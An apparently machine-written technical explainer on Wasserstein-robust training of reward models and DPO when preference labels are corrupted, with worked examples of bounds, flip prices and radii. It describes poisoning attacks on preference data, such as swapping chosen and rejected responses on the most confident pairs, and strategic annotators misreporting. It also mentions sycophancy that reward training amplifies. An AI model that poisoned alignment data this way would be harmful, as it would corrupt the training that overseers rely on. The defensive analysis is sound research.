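# Wasserstein-robust training of reward models on corrupted preference labels: what the worst-case bound certifies and what it misses

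## Reward models, corrupted labels and the idea of worst-case training

A reward model scores an AI system's responses, and is trained to give better responses higher scores. Its training data consist of preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Some of these labels are wrong. People misclick or share a blind spot, a few have reasons to lie, and anyone with access to the dataset can alter it afterwards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the recorded comparisons, while Wasserstein-robust training minimises the highest average loss over all data distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the recorded one. If the uncorrupted data also lie within that distance, this worst-case loss is an upper limit on the model's average loss on them.

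### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choice probabilities. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The probability that someone chooses the response with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. The formula therefore already allows for some disagreement, since at a gap of 1 about 27 honest choices in 100 go to the response with the lower reward. Those choices are part of the clean distribution, the distribution the comparisons would have had without corruption.

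The label y is +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. If the model gives the two responses rewards r₁ and r₂, the margin m = y(r₁ − r₂) is the chosen response's reward minus the other's, and it is negative when the model and the label disagree. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of the loss log(1 + exp(−m)). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Reversing a label changes m to −m and raises the loss by m, so one wrong label on a pair the model is sure about adds a lot to the average.

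Large reward models are usually neural networks in which every layer is trained, but the theory is cleanest for a simpler design. A frozen language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers (the features), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with weights w. The reward gap is then w·x, where x is the first response's features minus the second's. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and minimising its average is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for two-way outcomes, with x as input and y as outcome. There is no constant term because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the gap unchanged. Results about robust logistic regression therefore apply directly to this kind of reward model.

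### What the reward model is for

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer first trains a language model on good examples, then fits the reward model, and finally adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with strength β keeps the adjusted model's response probabilities close to those of the model it started from. Because the final step favours high-scoring responses, errors in the reward model turn into errors in the language model's behaviour.

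Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. For any given reward, the best language model under the penalty has a known formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the adjusted model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the margin m can be computed from the two models' probabilities. DPO puts this margin into the same loss, log(1 + exp(−m)). A wrong label therefore harms training through the same formula, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

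### How labels go wrong

Carelessness is the most familiar source of corrupted labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their selection. The annotators caught 9% of the 200 swaps, so someone who clicks the wrong button is unlikely to notice later, even when asked for reasons. Such slips are about as close to random as label errors get, but inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dropped the least consistent annotators. The majority verdict on harm then reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random error should have left the averages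 roughly unchanged.

A bias that most annotators share is harder to see because it produces agreement. The standard example is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence from several collection pipelines that annotators tend to pick the longer response. Flattery is a more contested example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how far each response in three preference datasets validated the user. Overall, the preferred responses were only slightly more validating. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the share of comparisons in Chatbot Arena, an open voting site, where the preferred response was more validating than its rival exceeded the share where it was less validating by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected across five countries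 to capture differing values, the difference was −2.3 points. So the bias depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they are given.

Collecting more labels from the same annotators measures their shared bias more precisely but does not remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a shared bias towards the user's stated view passes into a Bradley-Terry reward. The recorded choices in these datasets are the ones the annotators made, so to count them as corrupted, the builder has to define the clean distribution as the choices of some more careful or better-informed judge. The builder usually has no sample of those choices.

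Strategic annotators deliberately report preferences they don't hold. A labeller who wants a chatbot to repeat a favoured political narrative can mark the slanted response as better even when the other one is plainly more useful. In the formal model in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), each labeller may answer as if they had a different reward function, chosen for its effect on the finished system. In one of the paper's constructions, a single labeller who disagrees with the rest overstates a preference on a feature that nobody values, including that labeller, and so moves the result away from what everyone else wants.

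Outsiders can also corrupt labels deliberately. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, notes that an attacker can tamper with training data by reversing labels, inserting new records or modifying existing ones. With preference data, the simplest attack is to swap the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in selected pairs. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, simulate an attacker who swaps the responses in the pairs with the largest reward gaps, where the right answer is clearest.

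These sources differ in what decides which labels go wrong. A careless slip depends on very little, although Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, model ordinary human noise as more frequent where the two options are nearly equal. A shared bias depends on the content of the responses. Strategic and planted labels depend on what the person supplying them expects training to do with them, so they can change whenever the training method does. The corrupted share α is the fraction of recorded labels that differ from their clean values, and it doesn't measure which labels are wrong or why. When Wu reversed 30% of labels, reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest left it mostly intact.

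Methods for handling wrong labels divide the same way. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates methods that assume a model of the noise, such as a known rate of random flips, from worst-case methods, which assume no pattern. A noise model is accurate and takes little computation when it fits. The main argument for worst-case methods is that there is little reason to expect a noise model to fit labels that someone has chosen deliberately. The same paper argues, however, that standard worst-case methods tend to be too conservative.

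### Measuring the distance between two datasets

Training against every distribution near the recorded data requires a measure of nearness. The Wasserstein distance is based on the least costly way to turn one distribution into another, where the ground cost is the cost of moving a unit of probability from one record to another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares this to reshaping one pile of dirt into another. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) defines the ground cost as the distance between the two records' feature differences, plus a fixed penalty κ if their labels differ. Choosing a high κ reflects trust in the labels.

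This example uses four comparisons, each with a single feature and probability 1/4, and sets κ = 1. The table gives the clean labels and two corrupted versions.

| Record | Feature difference x | Clean label | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Recording A has one wrong label, on record 4. Three quarters of the probability is on +1 in A, compared with half in the clean data, so any plan must reverse the label on at least a quarter of the probability. The distance is therefore at least ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Reversing only record 4 achieves this minimum, so the distance is exactly 0.25.

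Recording B has two wrong labels, on records 2 and 3. Reversing both would give a transport total of 0.5, but moving the −1 at x = 0.4 to 0.2 and the +1 at x = 0.2 to 0.4 gives a smaller one. Each move carries a quarter of the probability a distance of 0.2, so the total is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. B has twice as many errors as A but lies closer to the clean data, because its two errors fall in opposite directions on almost identical comparisons and nearly cancel. The Wasserstein distance measures the change in the whole distribution, not the number of wrong labels.

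### The ball, the worst case and the certificate

The Wasserstein ball, also called the ambiguity set, is the collection of all distributions whose distance from the recorded data is at most a radius ρ. A model's worst-case loss is the highest average loss it has under any distribution in the ball. Robust training picks the weights that make this figure as small as possible:

minimise over w the maximum, over all distributions Q within distance ρ of the recorded data, of the average of log(1 + exp(−m)) under Q.

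One can read this as a game in which the trainer picks w and an imaginary opponent then rearranges the data within a budget of ρ. When ρ = 0, the opponent cannot change the data, and the problem is ordinary logistic regression.

On recording A of the four records, a model with w = 1 has an average loss of 0.89. A budget of ρ = 0.25 allows the opponent to reverse exactly one label. Reversing record 1, where the margin is 2, does the most harm and adds 2/4 = 0.5 to the average loss. Shifting feature differences instead could add at most 0.25. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.89 + 0.5 = 1.39. The same model's loss on the clean data is 0.39, well below this limit.

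The opponent here corrupted a correct label and left the wrong one unchanged. The worst case therefore adds a second corruption rather than repairing the first, which explains much of the slack in the bound. Repair would require optimising for the best distribution in the set rather than the worst. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that this approach recovers many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers.

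A certificate guarantees that a model's average loss on the clean distribution is at most its worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball, provided the ball contains the clean distribution. This follows because the worst-case loss is the maximum average loss over all distributions in the ball. The argument doesn't depend on who changed the labels or why. A deliberate reversal and an accidental click count equally toward the Wasserstein distance if they turn the same record into the same other record. This makes the method attractive against deliberate corruption, but it is difficult to ensure that the ball contains the clean distribution.

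### Where the method comes from

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace worst-case optimisation over distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues applied the Wasserstein ball to logistic regression and turned worst-case training into a convex problem that standard software can solve. They were concerned with small samples of uncorrupted data. Farokhi applied the ball to poisoned data in 2020, with a guarantee for the unpoisoned distribution that assumes nothing about the attacker except a limit on the poisoning. In Farokhi's experiments, which included wine ratings, the protected models did better than unprotected ones under heavy poisoning and worse when there was none. Xu and colleagues built Wasserstein DPO in 2025 for users whose preferences differ from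 those of the annotators, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still presents the approach as a hedge against shifted preferences. Jian and Yang gave prompts and labels separate balls in 2026. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1 and the opponent can change labels in no other way, their label radius is the largest share of label probability that the opponent may reverse.

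A user of such a certificate needs to know whether the clean distribution is in the ball and whether average loss is the right thing to bound. Nobody observes the clean distribution, so the radius rests on an assumption about how much corruption there was and how far it moved the data. Relabelling a sample can expose careless errors, but not a bias that the new annotators share with the old ones. A low bound on average loss also doesn't show that a model can rank responses. On recording A, a model with w = 0 gives every response the same reward, so it cannot rank anything. Its loss is nevertheless 0.69 under every distribution, well below the 1.39 of the model with w = 1, and its certificate is valid. Averages can also hide large errors on a small part of the data. If an attacker reverses every comparison on a topic that makes up 1% of the data, and the trained model ends up with a margin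 of −3 there instead of +3, the average loss on clean data rises by only 0.03.

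## Choosing the price of a changed label

The certificate covers every change to the data whose transport cost is at most the radius ρ, so its protection depends on how that cost is defined. In the ground cost of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, changing a feature difference from x to x′ costs ‖x − x′‖, for any choice of norm, plus κ if the labels differ. The price of a changed label, κ, is therefore also a length, because reversing one label costs as much as moving a feature difference by a distance κ. A builder who doubles every feature has to double κ and ρ to keep the same ball.

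Whether a label-flip price such as κ = 1 is high or low therefore depends on the length of the feature differences. If two responses differ by about 1 in each of 4,096 features, their feature difference x has a Euclidean length of about 64, and κ = 1 is very low by comparison. If the builder scales each response's features to length 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, and κ = 1 is substantial.

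### The exact worst-case loss

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reduced the search to a convex problem with one extra variable, λ. For given weights w, the worst-case loss is the lowest value, over all λ ≥ ‖w‖\*, of

λρ + average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + average of max(0, m − λκ).

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value of w·x when x has length 1. If the ground cost measures a feature change by its Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If it uses the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

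The formula comes from replacing the fixed budget ρ with a penalty. Suppose the opponent may make any change, but λ is subtracted from the loss for each unit of transport. An opponent who stays within the budget incurs a penalty of at most λρ, so adding λρ to the highest penalized loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The problem then splits into a separate decision for each record.

- Moving x by a distance t lowers the margin by at most t‖w‖\*. The slope of the loss is never steeper than 1, so the loss rises by at most t‖w‖\* as well. The move costs λt, so it never pays when λ ≥ ‖w‖\*. With a smaller λ, very long moves would bring unlimited profit, which is why the formula excludes those values.
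- Reversing the label raises the loss by exactly m and costs λκ. The opponent does it only if m is larger than λκ, and gains max(0, m − λκ).

Every permitted λ gives a valid upper limit, and a duality theorem guarantees that the lowest such limit equals the worst-case loss. The first of the three terms is the average loss, which ordinary training minimises. The term λρ counts the whole budget at λ per unit. The last term includes only records where reversing the label would raise the loss by more than λ times the budget the reversal uses, so it is zero wherever the model disagrees with the label. Training minimises the total over w and λ together. In 2015, a standard solver took 9.2 seconds to do this for 1,000 records, compared with 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

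Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, also worked out how the opponent uses the budget. Each unit raises the loss by ‖w‖\* if used to move features, or by m/κ if used to reverse a label with margin m. The opponent therefore reverses labels in order of decreasing margin, stops when the margins fall to κ‖w‖\*, and uses anything left on features. This is why the whole budget went on record 1's label in the earlier example.

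The feature moves are less realistic. The loss has a slope close to 1 only at very negative margins, so to increase the loss at the full rate, the opponent has to move a tiny fraction of one record's probability extremely far. No real pair of responses has features that extreme, so the λρ term tends to overstate the danger from unfamiliar or edited text. The upper bound still holds, because excluding impossible moves can only lower the worst case.

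### Flip prices that leave only a norm penalty

As κ grows, fewer labels are worth reversing. In the limit of infinite κ the last term disappears, the best λ is ‖w‖\*, and the worst-case loss becomes

ρ‖w‖\* + average of log(1 + exp(−m)).

This is norm-regularised logistic regression, which statisticians have long used to stop a model from overfitting a small sample. Kuhn and colleagues point out that interpreting such penalties as Wasserstein robustness assumes that the outputs, here the preference labels, are certain. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues considered that assumption untenable in most applications and suggested a finite κ instead.

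However, a finite κ may not change anything. The margin m can't exceed ‖w‖\* times the length of x, and λ is at least ‖w‖\*, so m is at most λ‖x‖. Once κ reaches the length of the longest feature difference in the data, m − λκ is zero or negative for every record, whatever the weights and the radius, and the result is the same norm penalty that infinite κ would give. With each response's features scaled to length 1, this happens at κ = 2. A builder who sets a finite κ could therefore believe that the model has some protection against wrong labels when it is only an ordinary regularised model. To check for this, the builder can compare the training margins with κ‖w‖\*. If no margin is larger, the opponent is not reversing any labels.

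The norm penalty is still relevant to reversed choices, because a dataset can list the same two responses in either order. Swapping the order changes the sign of both x and y and leaves the margin unchanged. The opponent can therefore imitate a reversed label by moving x to −x, a distance of 2‖x‖.

If κ is infinite on recording A, every distribution in the ball has the same share of +1 labels as the recording. The clean data have a smaller share, so they are infinitely far away. But moving record 4 from x = −2 to x = 2 gives data on which every model has the same loss as on the clean data, and the transport distance is only 4 × ¼ = 1. A radius of 1 is therefore enough for a valid bound. For w = 1 that bound is 0.89 + 1 = 1.89, compared with 1.39 for κ = 1 and ρ = 0.25. The bound is still useful against reversed labels when κ is infinite, but it is much looser.

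Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with infinite κ on a radar dataset, two medical datasets and three pairs of handwritten digits. Setting κ = 1 raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 1 percentage points on all six tasks. The average of the highest losses fell by 4% to 43%, and a wider range of radii gave good results on the radar data. They did not corrupt any labels, so these gains show that allowing for label uncertainty helps with small samples, but not whether it helps against deliberate flips.

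### Letting only the labels change

An annotator can misreport a choice but usually can't edit the responses, and a builder who keeps the original text can undo any edits. If only the labels are in doubt, it makes sense to forbid changes to the features. The opponent can then change only labels, at κ per unit of probability, so it can reverse at most a share ρ/κ of them.

Every reversal costs the same, so the opponent starts with the largest margin, works downwards, and stops when the budget runs out or the margins reach zero. The worst-case loss is

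average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + (ρ/κ) × the mean of max(m, 0) over the share ρ/κ of the data with the largest margins.

The earlier formula gives the same result if λ can be any nonnegative number, and λκ is then the margin at which the opponent stops reversing labels. For a linear reward model the problem remains convex, because the worst-case loss is the maximum of ordinary logistic losses, one for each way of reversing labels within the budget.

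Ten records with margins 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.5 have an average loss of 0.48. With ρ/κ = 0.2, the opponent reverses the labels with margins 4 and 3. This adds (4 + 3)/10 = 0.70, or 0.2 times their mean of 3.5, and the worst-case loss is 1.18. With ρ/κ = 0.25, the opponent can also reverse half of the third record, and the addition rises to 0.80. With ρ/κ = 0.8, the opponent reverses all eight labels with positive margins and adds 1.30. A larger budget adds nothing more, since reversing either of the last two labels would lower the loss.

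The next table uses these margins to show how much the opponent adds to the average loss when features can move as well, with ‖w‖\* = 1. One column keeps ρ at 0.2, and the other raises ρ in proportion to κ, so that the budget is always enough to change a fifth of the labels.

| Flip price κ | Added loss with ρ = 0.2 | Added loss with ρ = 0.2κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
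| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

At a fixed radius ρ, raising the flip price κ lowers the worst-case loss, but only because the ball covers fewer wrong labels. At κ = 5, the budget could reverse only 4% of the labels. If the radius rises to keep covering a fifth of the labels, the bound gets looser, because the opponent can use the larger budget to move features. With features fixed, the added loss is 0.70 at every κ as long as ρ/κ is 0.2. A builder who is worried only about labels can therefore forbid feature moves without loosening the bound for the same share of labels, and at the two higher values of κ in the table, doing so tightens it.

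Choosing the most valuable changes within a budget, splitting the last one if necessary, is a fractional knapsack problem. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, solve one for the opposite case, where features can change, labels can't, and the loss is the share of misclassified records. Their opponent starts with the records closest to misclassification, because every error adds the same loss and those records need the smallest changes. With label flips, each flip uses the same amount of the budget but adds a different amount of loss, so the opponent starts with the records on which the model is most confident. Auditing only the records near the decision boundary would therefore miss the flips that raise this bound the most.

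Fixing the features also limits the bound to the loss on the recorded response pairs with clean labels, because every distribution in the label-only ball contains those pairs in their recorded proportions. The bound doesn't cover new prompts, however large the radius, so bounding the loss on them requires a separate allowance for sampling error.

### One budget for the dataset or one for each pair

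So far the opponent has had a single budget for the whole dataset and could spend all of it on a few labels. Jian and Yang, in TPO, give each pair its own budget instead. DPO data list the chosen response first, so every recorded label is +1, and for each pair the opponent may move a share of up to ρ of the probability from +1 to −1. Moving a share ε gives an expected loss of

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm.

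This is a straight line in ε. The opponent therefore uses the full ρ when the margin is positive and changes nothing when it is negative, and the worst-case loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang call the added term a one-sided margin penalty and show that it gives the loss on each pair a finite minimum. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, but the penalised loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) if ρ is below one half. This target margin is 4.60 for ρ = 0.01, 2.94 for ρ = 0.05 and 1.39 for ρ = 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those are the reward gaps at which people choose the better response 99%, 95% and 80% of the time. Training therefore doesn't push the model's confidence in a label above the label's assumed reliability. When ρ is 0.5 or more, the target margin is zero, so training on the label no longer favours either response.

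For positive margins, this is the same loss as in conservative DPO (cDPO), which assumes that a random share ε of the labels is wrong. When the model disagrees with a label, cDPO lowers the loss by ε times the size of the margin, because some of those labels are probably mistakes. The worst-case loss does not include this reduction, so a wrong label that the model disagrees with still affects the weights at full strength. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces cDPO's single ε with a flip probability that varies from pair to pair. The worst-case budget ρ can also vary by pair, with larger values for close calls, without changing the form of the penalty.

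Two related methods use per-pair or per-list budgets for other kinds of feedback. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers annotators who rank several responses at once. The opponent may move a share ρ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other, and the most harmful choice is always the reverse of the model's own ranking. Sorting the responses finds this ranking, so with eight responses there is no need to try all 40,320 orders. With two responses, the method's loss is identical to TPO's label-level loss.

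*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) starts from a preference probability instead of a single recorded choice. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response. With ρ = 0.1, the opponent can change that figure to anything from 60% to 80%, and picks the end of the range that increases the model's loss. The added loss is ρ times the absolute reward gap, so the penalty applies even when the model gives the higher reward to the response that most annotators rejected. The penalty in TPO is one-sided only because a single recorded label counts as a probability of 100%, which can only fall.

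On the ten margins above, a budget of 0.2 for each pair adds 0.2 × 13/10 = 0.26, which brings the worst-case loss to 0.74. A pooled budget for the same share of labels gave 1.18. An opponent with a pooled budget can always do at least as much harm, because it can choose to move a fifth of every label's probability. The difference comes entirely from the spread of the margins, so the two penalties would be the same if all the margins were equal. A model that could set every margin freely would end up at the same target under either penalty, but real models can't, because records share the same weights.

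The difference matters most for planted labels. Suppose an attacker has reversed the two labels with margins 4 and 3. The clean loss is then 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.18, which equals the pooled bound. The per-pair bound of 0.74 is too low because a per-pair budget of 0.2 does not allow any single label to be completely wrong, even though the share of corrupted labels is also 20%.

A per-pair budget describes doubt spread across the whole dataset. If each label has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, given everything in the records, then the expected clean loss is at most 0.74. Careless mistakes and close calls can fit this description, and Wu and colleagues likewise motivate their budget with inconsistent annotators, near-ties and noise in the reward model that supplies the rankings. A pooled budget describes a limited number of labels that may be completely wrong, wherever that does the most harm.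 This fits someone who can edit part of the file, or a small group of annotators who lie. Neither budget handles a bias shared by most annotators well. Such a bias can reverse a label completely, which a per-pair budget below 1 rules out, and it can affect so many pairs that a pooled budget large enough to cover it gives a very loose bound.

Jian and Yang's simulated attack on the pairs with the largest reward gaps closely resembles what a pooled opponent would do. The attack lies outside TPO's set of label distributions for any label radius below 1. TPO may still help against it, because limiting the margins also limits the model's confidence in any label, but TPO's label budget doesn't certify that protection.

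Builders face the same choice between a pooled budget and separate limits when features change. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ground cost, with a flip price κ, for its pooled ball. It also limits how far each record's features can move, to guard against attackers who alter inputs after training. That limit doesn't involve the labels. The table lists the main options and their effects on a model with fixed weights.

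| Choice | What the opponent can do | Effect on the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite κ, features can move | Reverse labels and move features, from one budget | Adds the lowest value of λρ + average of max(0, m − λκ), for λ ≥ ‖w‖\* |
| Infinite κ, or κ at least as long as the longest x | Move features; reversing labels is impossible or never worth the price | Adds ρ‖w‖\* |
| Labels only, pooled budget | Reverse any labels completely, up to a share ρ/κ of the data | Adds ρ/κ times the mean of the largest margins, counting positive ones only |
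| Labels only, budget for each pair (Jian and Yang) | Move up to a share ρ of each label's probability | Adds ρ times the average of max(m, 0) |
| Preference probabilities, budget for each pair (Li and colleagues) | Shift each probability by up to ρ in either direction | Adds ρ times the average absolute reward gap |
| Features only, limit for each record (Selvi and colleagues) | Move every x by up to a fixed distance | Lowers every margin by that distance times ‖w‖\* |

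Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest choosing between such sets by worst-case sensitivity, which is how fast the worst-case loss rises as the set starts to grow from zero. On the ten margins, this rate per unit of label share is 4 for a pooled budget (the largest margin) and 1.3 for a per-pair budget (the sum of the positive margins divided by ten). A small pooled budget therefore mainly penalises the model's most confident judgements, while a per-pair budget penalises every judgement that agrees with its label. The pooled budget is the better match for planted labels, but its drawback is that when the labels are correct, it most heavily penalises the comparisons the model has learned best.

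## Setting the radius and deriving the guarantee

The parameter κ sets how much a flipped label adds to the Wasserstein distance, and the radius ρ sets the largest distance the certificate covers. The recorded data differ from the clean distribution because some labels are corrupted and because even a clean finite sample never matches its source exactly. The radius has to cover both differences.

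### The certificate in three steps

Suppose that n comparisons are independent draws from the clean distribution, someone then reverses a share α of their labels, and the builder sees only the corrupted comparisons.

One transport plan moves each record, which carries probability 1/n, to its own clean version. The record moves a distance of 0 if its label is unchanged and κ if someone reversed it. With a fraction α of the labels reversed, the average distance moved is κα, so the Wasserstein distance between the recorded data and the clean sample is at most κα. In the earlier four-record example, κα equals the Wasserstein distance for recording A and exceeds it for recording B, whose two errors nearly cancel.

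The transport cost of this plan depends only on how many labels changed. It is κα even if the attacker read every comparison, knew the training method and the radius, and picked the most damaging flips. If 3% of the annotators lie and they supplied 8% of the labels, α is at most 8%.

The second step adds the distance between the clean sample and the clean distribution. Let s be an upper bound on this distance that holds with high probability, say 95%. By the triangle inequality, the recorded data then lie within κα + s of the clean distribution. Nobody can observe the clean sample once the labels have changed, but s still applies to it because the attacker changed labels only after the pairs were drawn. This step fails if the attacker also chose which prompts went into the dataset. It also requires independent draws, and five comparisons of answers to the same prompt are not independent.

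Third, we set ρ to at least κα + s. The ball then contains the clean distribution, so the clean loss is at most the worst-case loss for every model at once. Kuhn and colleagues state this uniform guarantee for samples without corruption. Uniformity matters more with corruption because the attacker tries to influence which weights training selects. A bound that held only for weights fixed in advance would not cover the trained model.

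The argument doesn't need random corruption, but it does need an upper limit on α. *When Human Preferences Flip* needs no such limit but does assume that flips are random. It estimates each label's flip probability from the lengths of the responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and the reward gap. If those estimates are accurate, training on the corrupted data has the same optimum as training on clean data, which is a stronger result than an upper bound. If an attacker flips labels in some other pattern, the estimates will be wrong, but κα won't change.

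If α is higher than the builder assumed, the certificate no longer holds, but the error is limited. When only the labels are in doubt, flipping an extra 2% of all labels can raise the clean loss above the stated bound by at most 0.02 times the margin at which the adversary's budget runs out, or 0.06 at a margin of 3.

### Farokhi's version for malicious records

Farokhi reached a similar guarantee from a different model of the attack. Each record is clean with probability 1 − β and malicious with probability β, and the malicious records are independent draws from a single distribution Q. If P is the clean distribution, moving the malicious share back to P costs at most β times the distance between Q and P. A sufficient radius is therefore

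ρ = sampling term + β × W(Q, P),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Because Q can be any distribution with moderate tails, the result covers records that an attacker invented as well as reversed labels.

The independence assumption is a serious restriction because it excludes an attacker who reads the dataset and reverses the pairs with the largest reward gaps. This attacker's malicious records depend on the clean ones, and the unaltered records are no longer a fair sample of P because they lack the clearest pairs. Pairing each record with its clean version avoids both problems.

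The distance W(Q, P) is also unknown, because the builder has no sample from either distribution, so the safe choice is its largest possible value. If each response's features have length 1, feature differences have length at most 2 and two such differences are at most 4 apart, so W(Q, P) is at most 4 + κ. With κ = 1 and 10% malicious records, that part of the radius is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the attacker could only reverse labels, 0.1 would be enough.

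Farokhi's main theorem also uses β for both the malicious share and the probability that the guarantee fails. Taken literally, the theorem gives a dataset with 20% malicious records a bound that holds with only 80% probability. As the malicious share approaches zero, the required radius grows without limit, because the bound must then hold with near certainty. The preceding lemma has a separate symbol for the failure probability, so working from the lemma avoids the problem.

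The experiments cover three datasets, each split in half for training and testing. On ratings of 1,599 red wines, Farokhi either replaced the features of some records with random noise or set their scores to 10, the maximum. On 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the attack replaced features with much larger noise before the model was trained to predict house prices. On 48,842 census records, it reversed the label for whether a person earned more than $50,000. On all three datasets, models with the penalty from the theory did better under attack than unpenalised models, though they did worse on the wine data when there was no attack.

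None of these attacks involved choosing records for their effect on the model, so the results provide little evidence about targeted flips. Farokhi also tried a range of penalty weights instead of computing one from the theorem. The experiments therefore support the penalty as a defence against crude corruption but do not test the certificate.

### Why the general sampling term is useless for large representations

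For clean data, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gave a radius at which the ball contains the source distribution with any chosen probability. Their result requires extreme feature values to be very rare, which always holds when the features are bounded. With n comparisons in d dimensions, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) when n is large. The table shows this factor for n = 100,000, without constants.

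| Dimensions d | n^(−1/d) for n = 100,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1,024 times as much |
| 30 | 0.68 | 1.1 billion times |
| 150 | 0.93 | about 10^45 times |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | about 10^1233 times |

A single comparison would give a factor of 1, and 100,000 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions lower it only to 0.997. With κ = 1, a radius of 0.997 would let the opponent reverse almost every label in the dataset.

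This rate comes from the distance itself rather than from a weak proof. A plan that turns the clean distribution into the sample has to move every possible feature difference to one of the 100,000 recorded ones. In many dimensions, almost every possible difference is far from the nearest recorded one. Kuhn and colleagues therefore describe the rate as essentially optimal.

One hope is that the features occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. *DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025), a study of robust training for language models, cites measurements of 30 to 150 effective dimensions in image and text networks. The table shows that even 30 is far too many.

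### Radii that shrink with the square root of the sample size

Kuhn and colleagues point out that the certificate holds as long as each model's worst-case loss is at least its clean loss, even if the ball doesn't contain the clean distribution. For one fixed model with bounded loss, the average loss over a clean sample typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The opponent raises the sample average by roughly ρ times the steepness of the loss, so a radius ρ proportional to 1/√n can offset this difference. Covering a whole family of models at once requires a larger multiple of 1/√n, which depends on how varied the family is.

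*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits Blanchet and co-workers with the first rule of this kind, which describes what happens as the sample grows while the dimension stays fixed. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) gave finite-sample bounds with no leftover error term. Those results assumed a squared Euclidean ground cost and a convex data space. Preference labels violate the convexity assumption because they take only the values −1 and +1.

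Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed those restrictions. Their theorem allows the ground cost that adds κ for a changed label, and it covers neural networks as well as linear models. For some constant C, any radius above C/√n gives a valid bound for all models in the family with high probability, provided that:

- the data are bounded;
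- the family of models is bounded and has finite Dudley entropy, a measure of how many clearly different loss functions it contains;
- the critical radius is above zero;
- the sample is large enough in relation to C and the critical radius.

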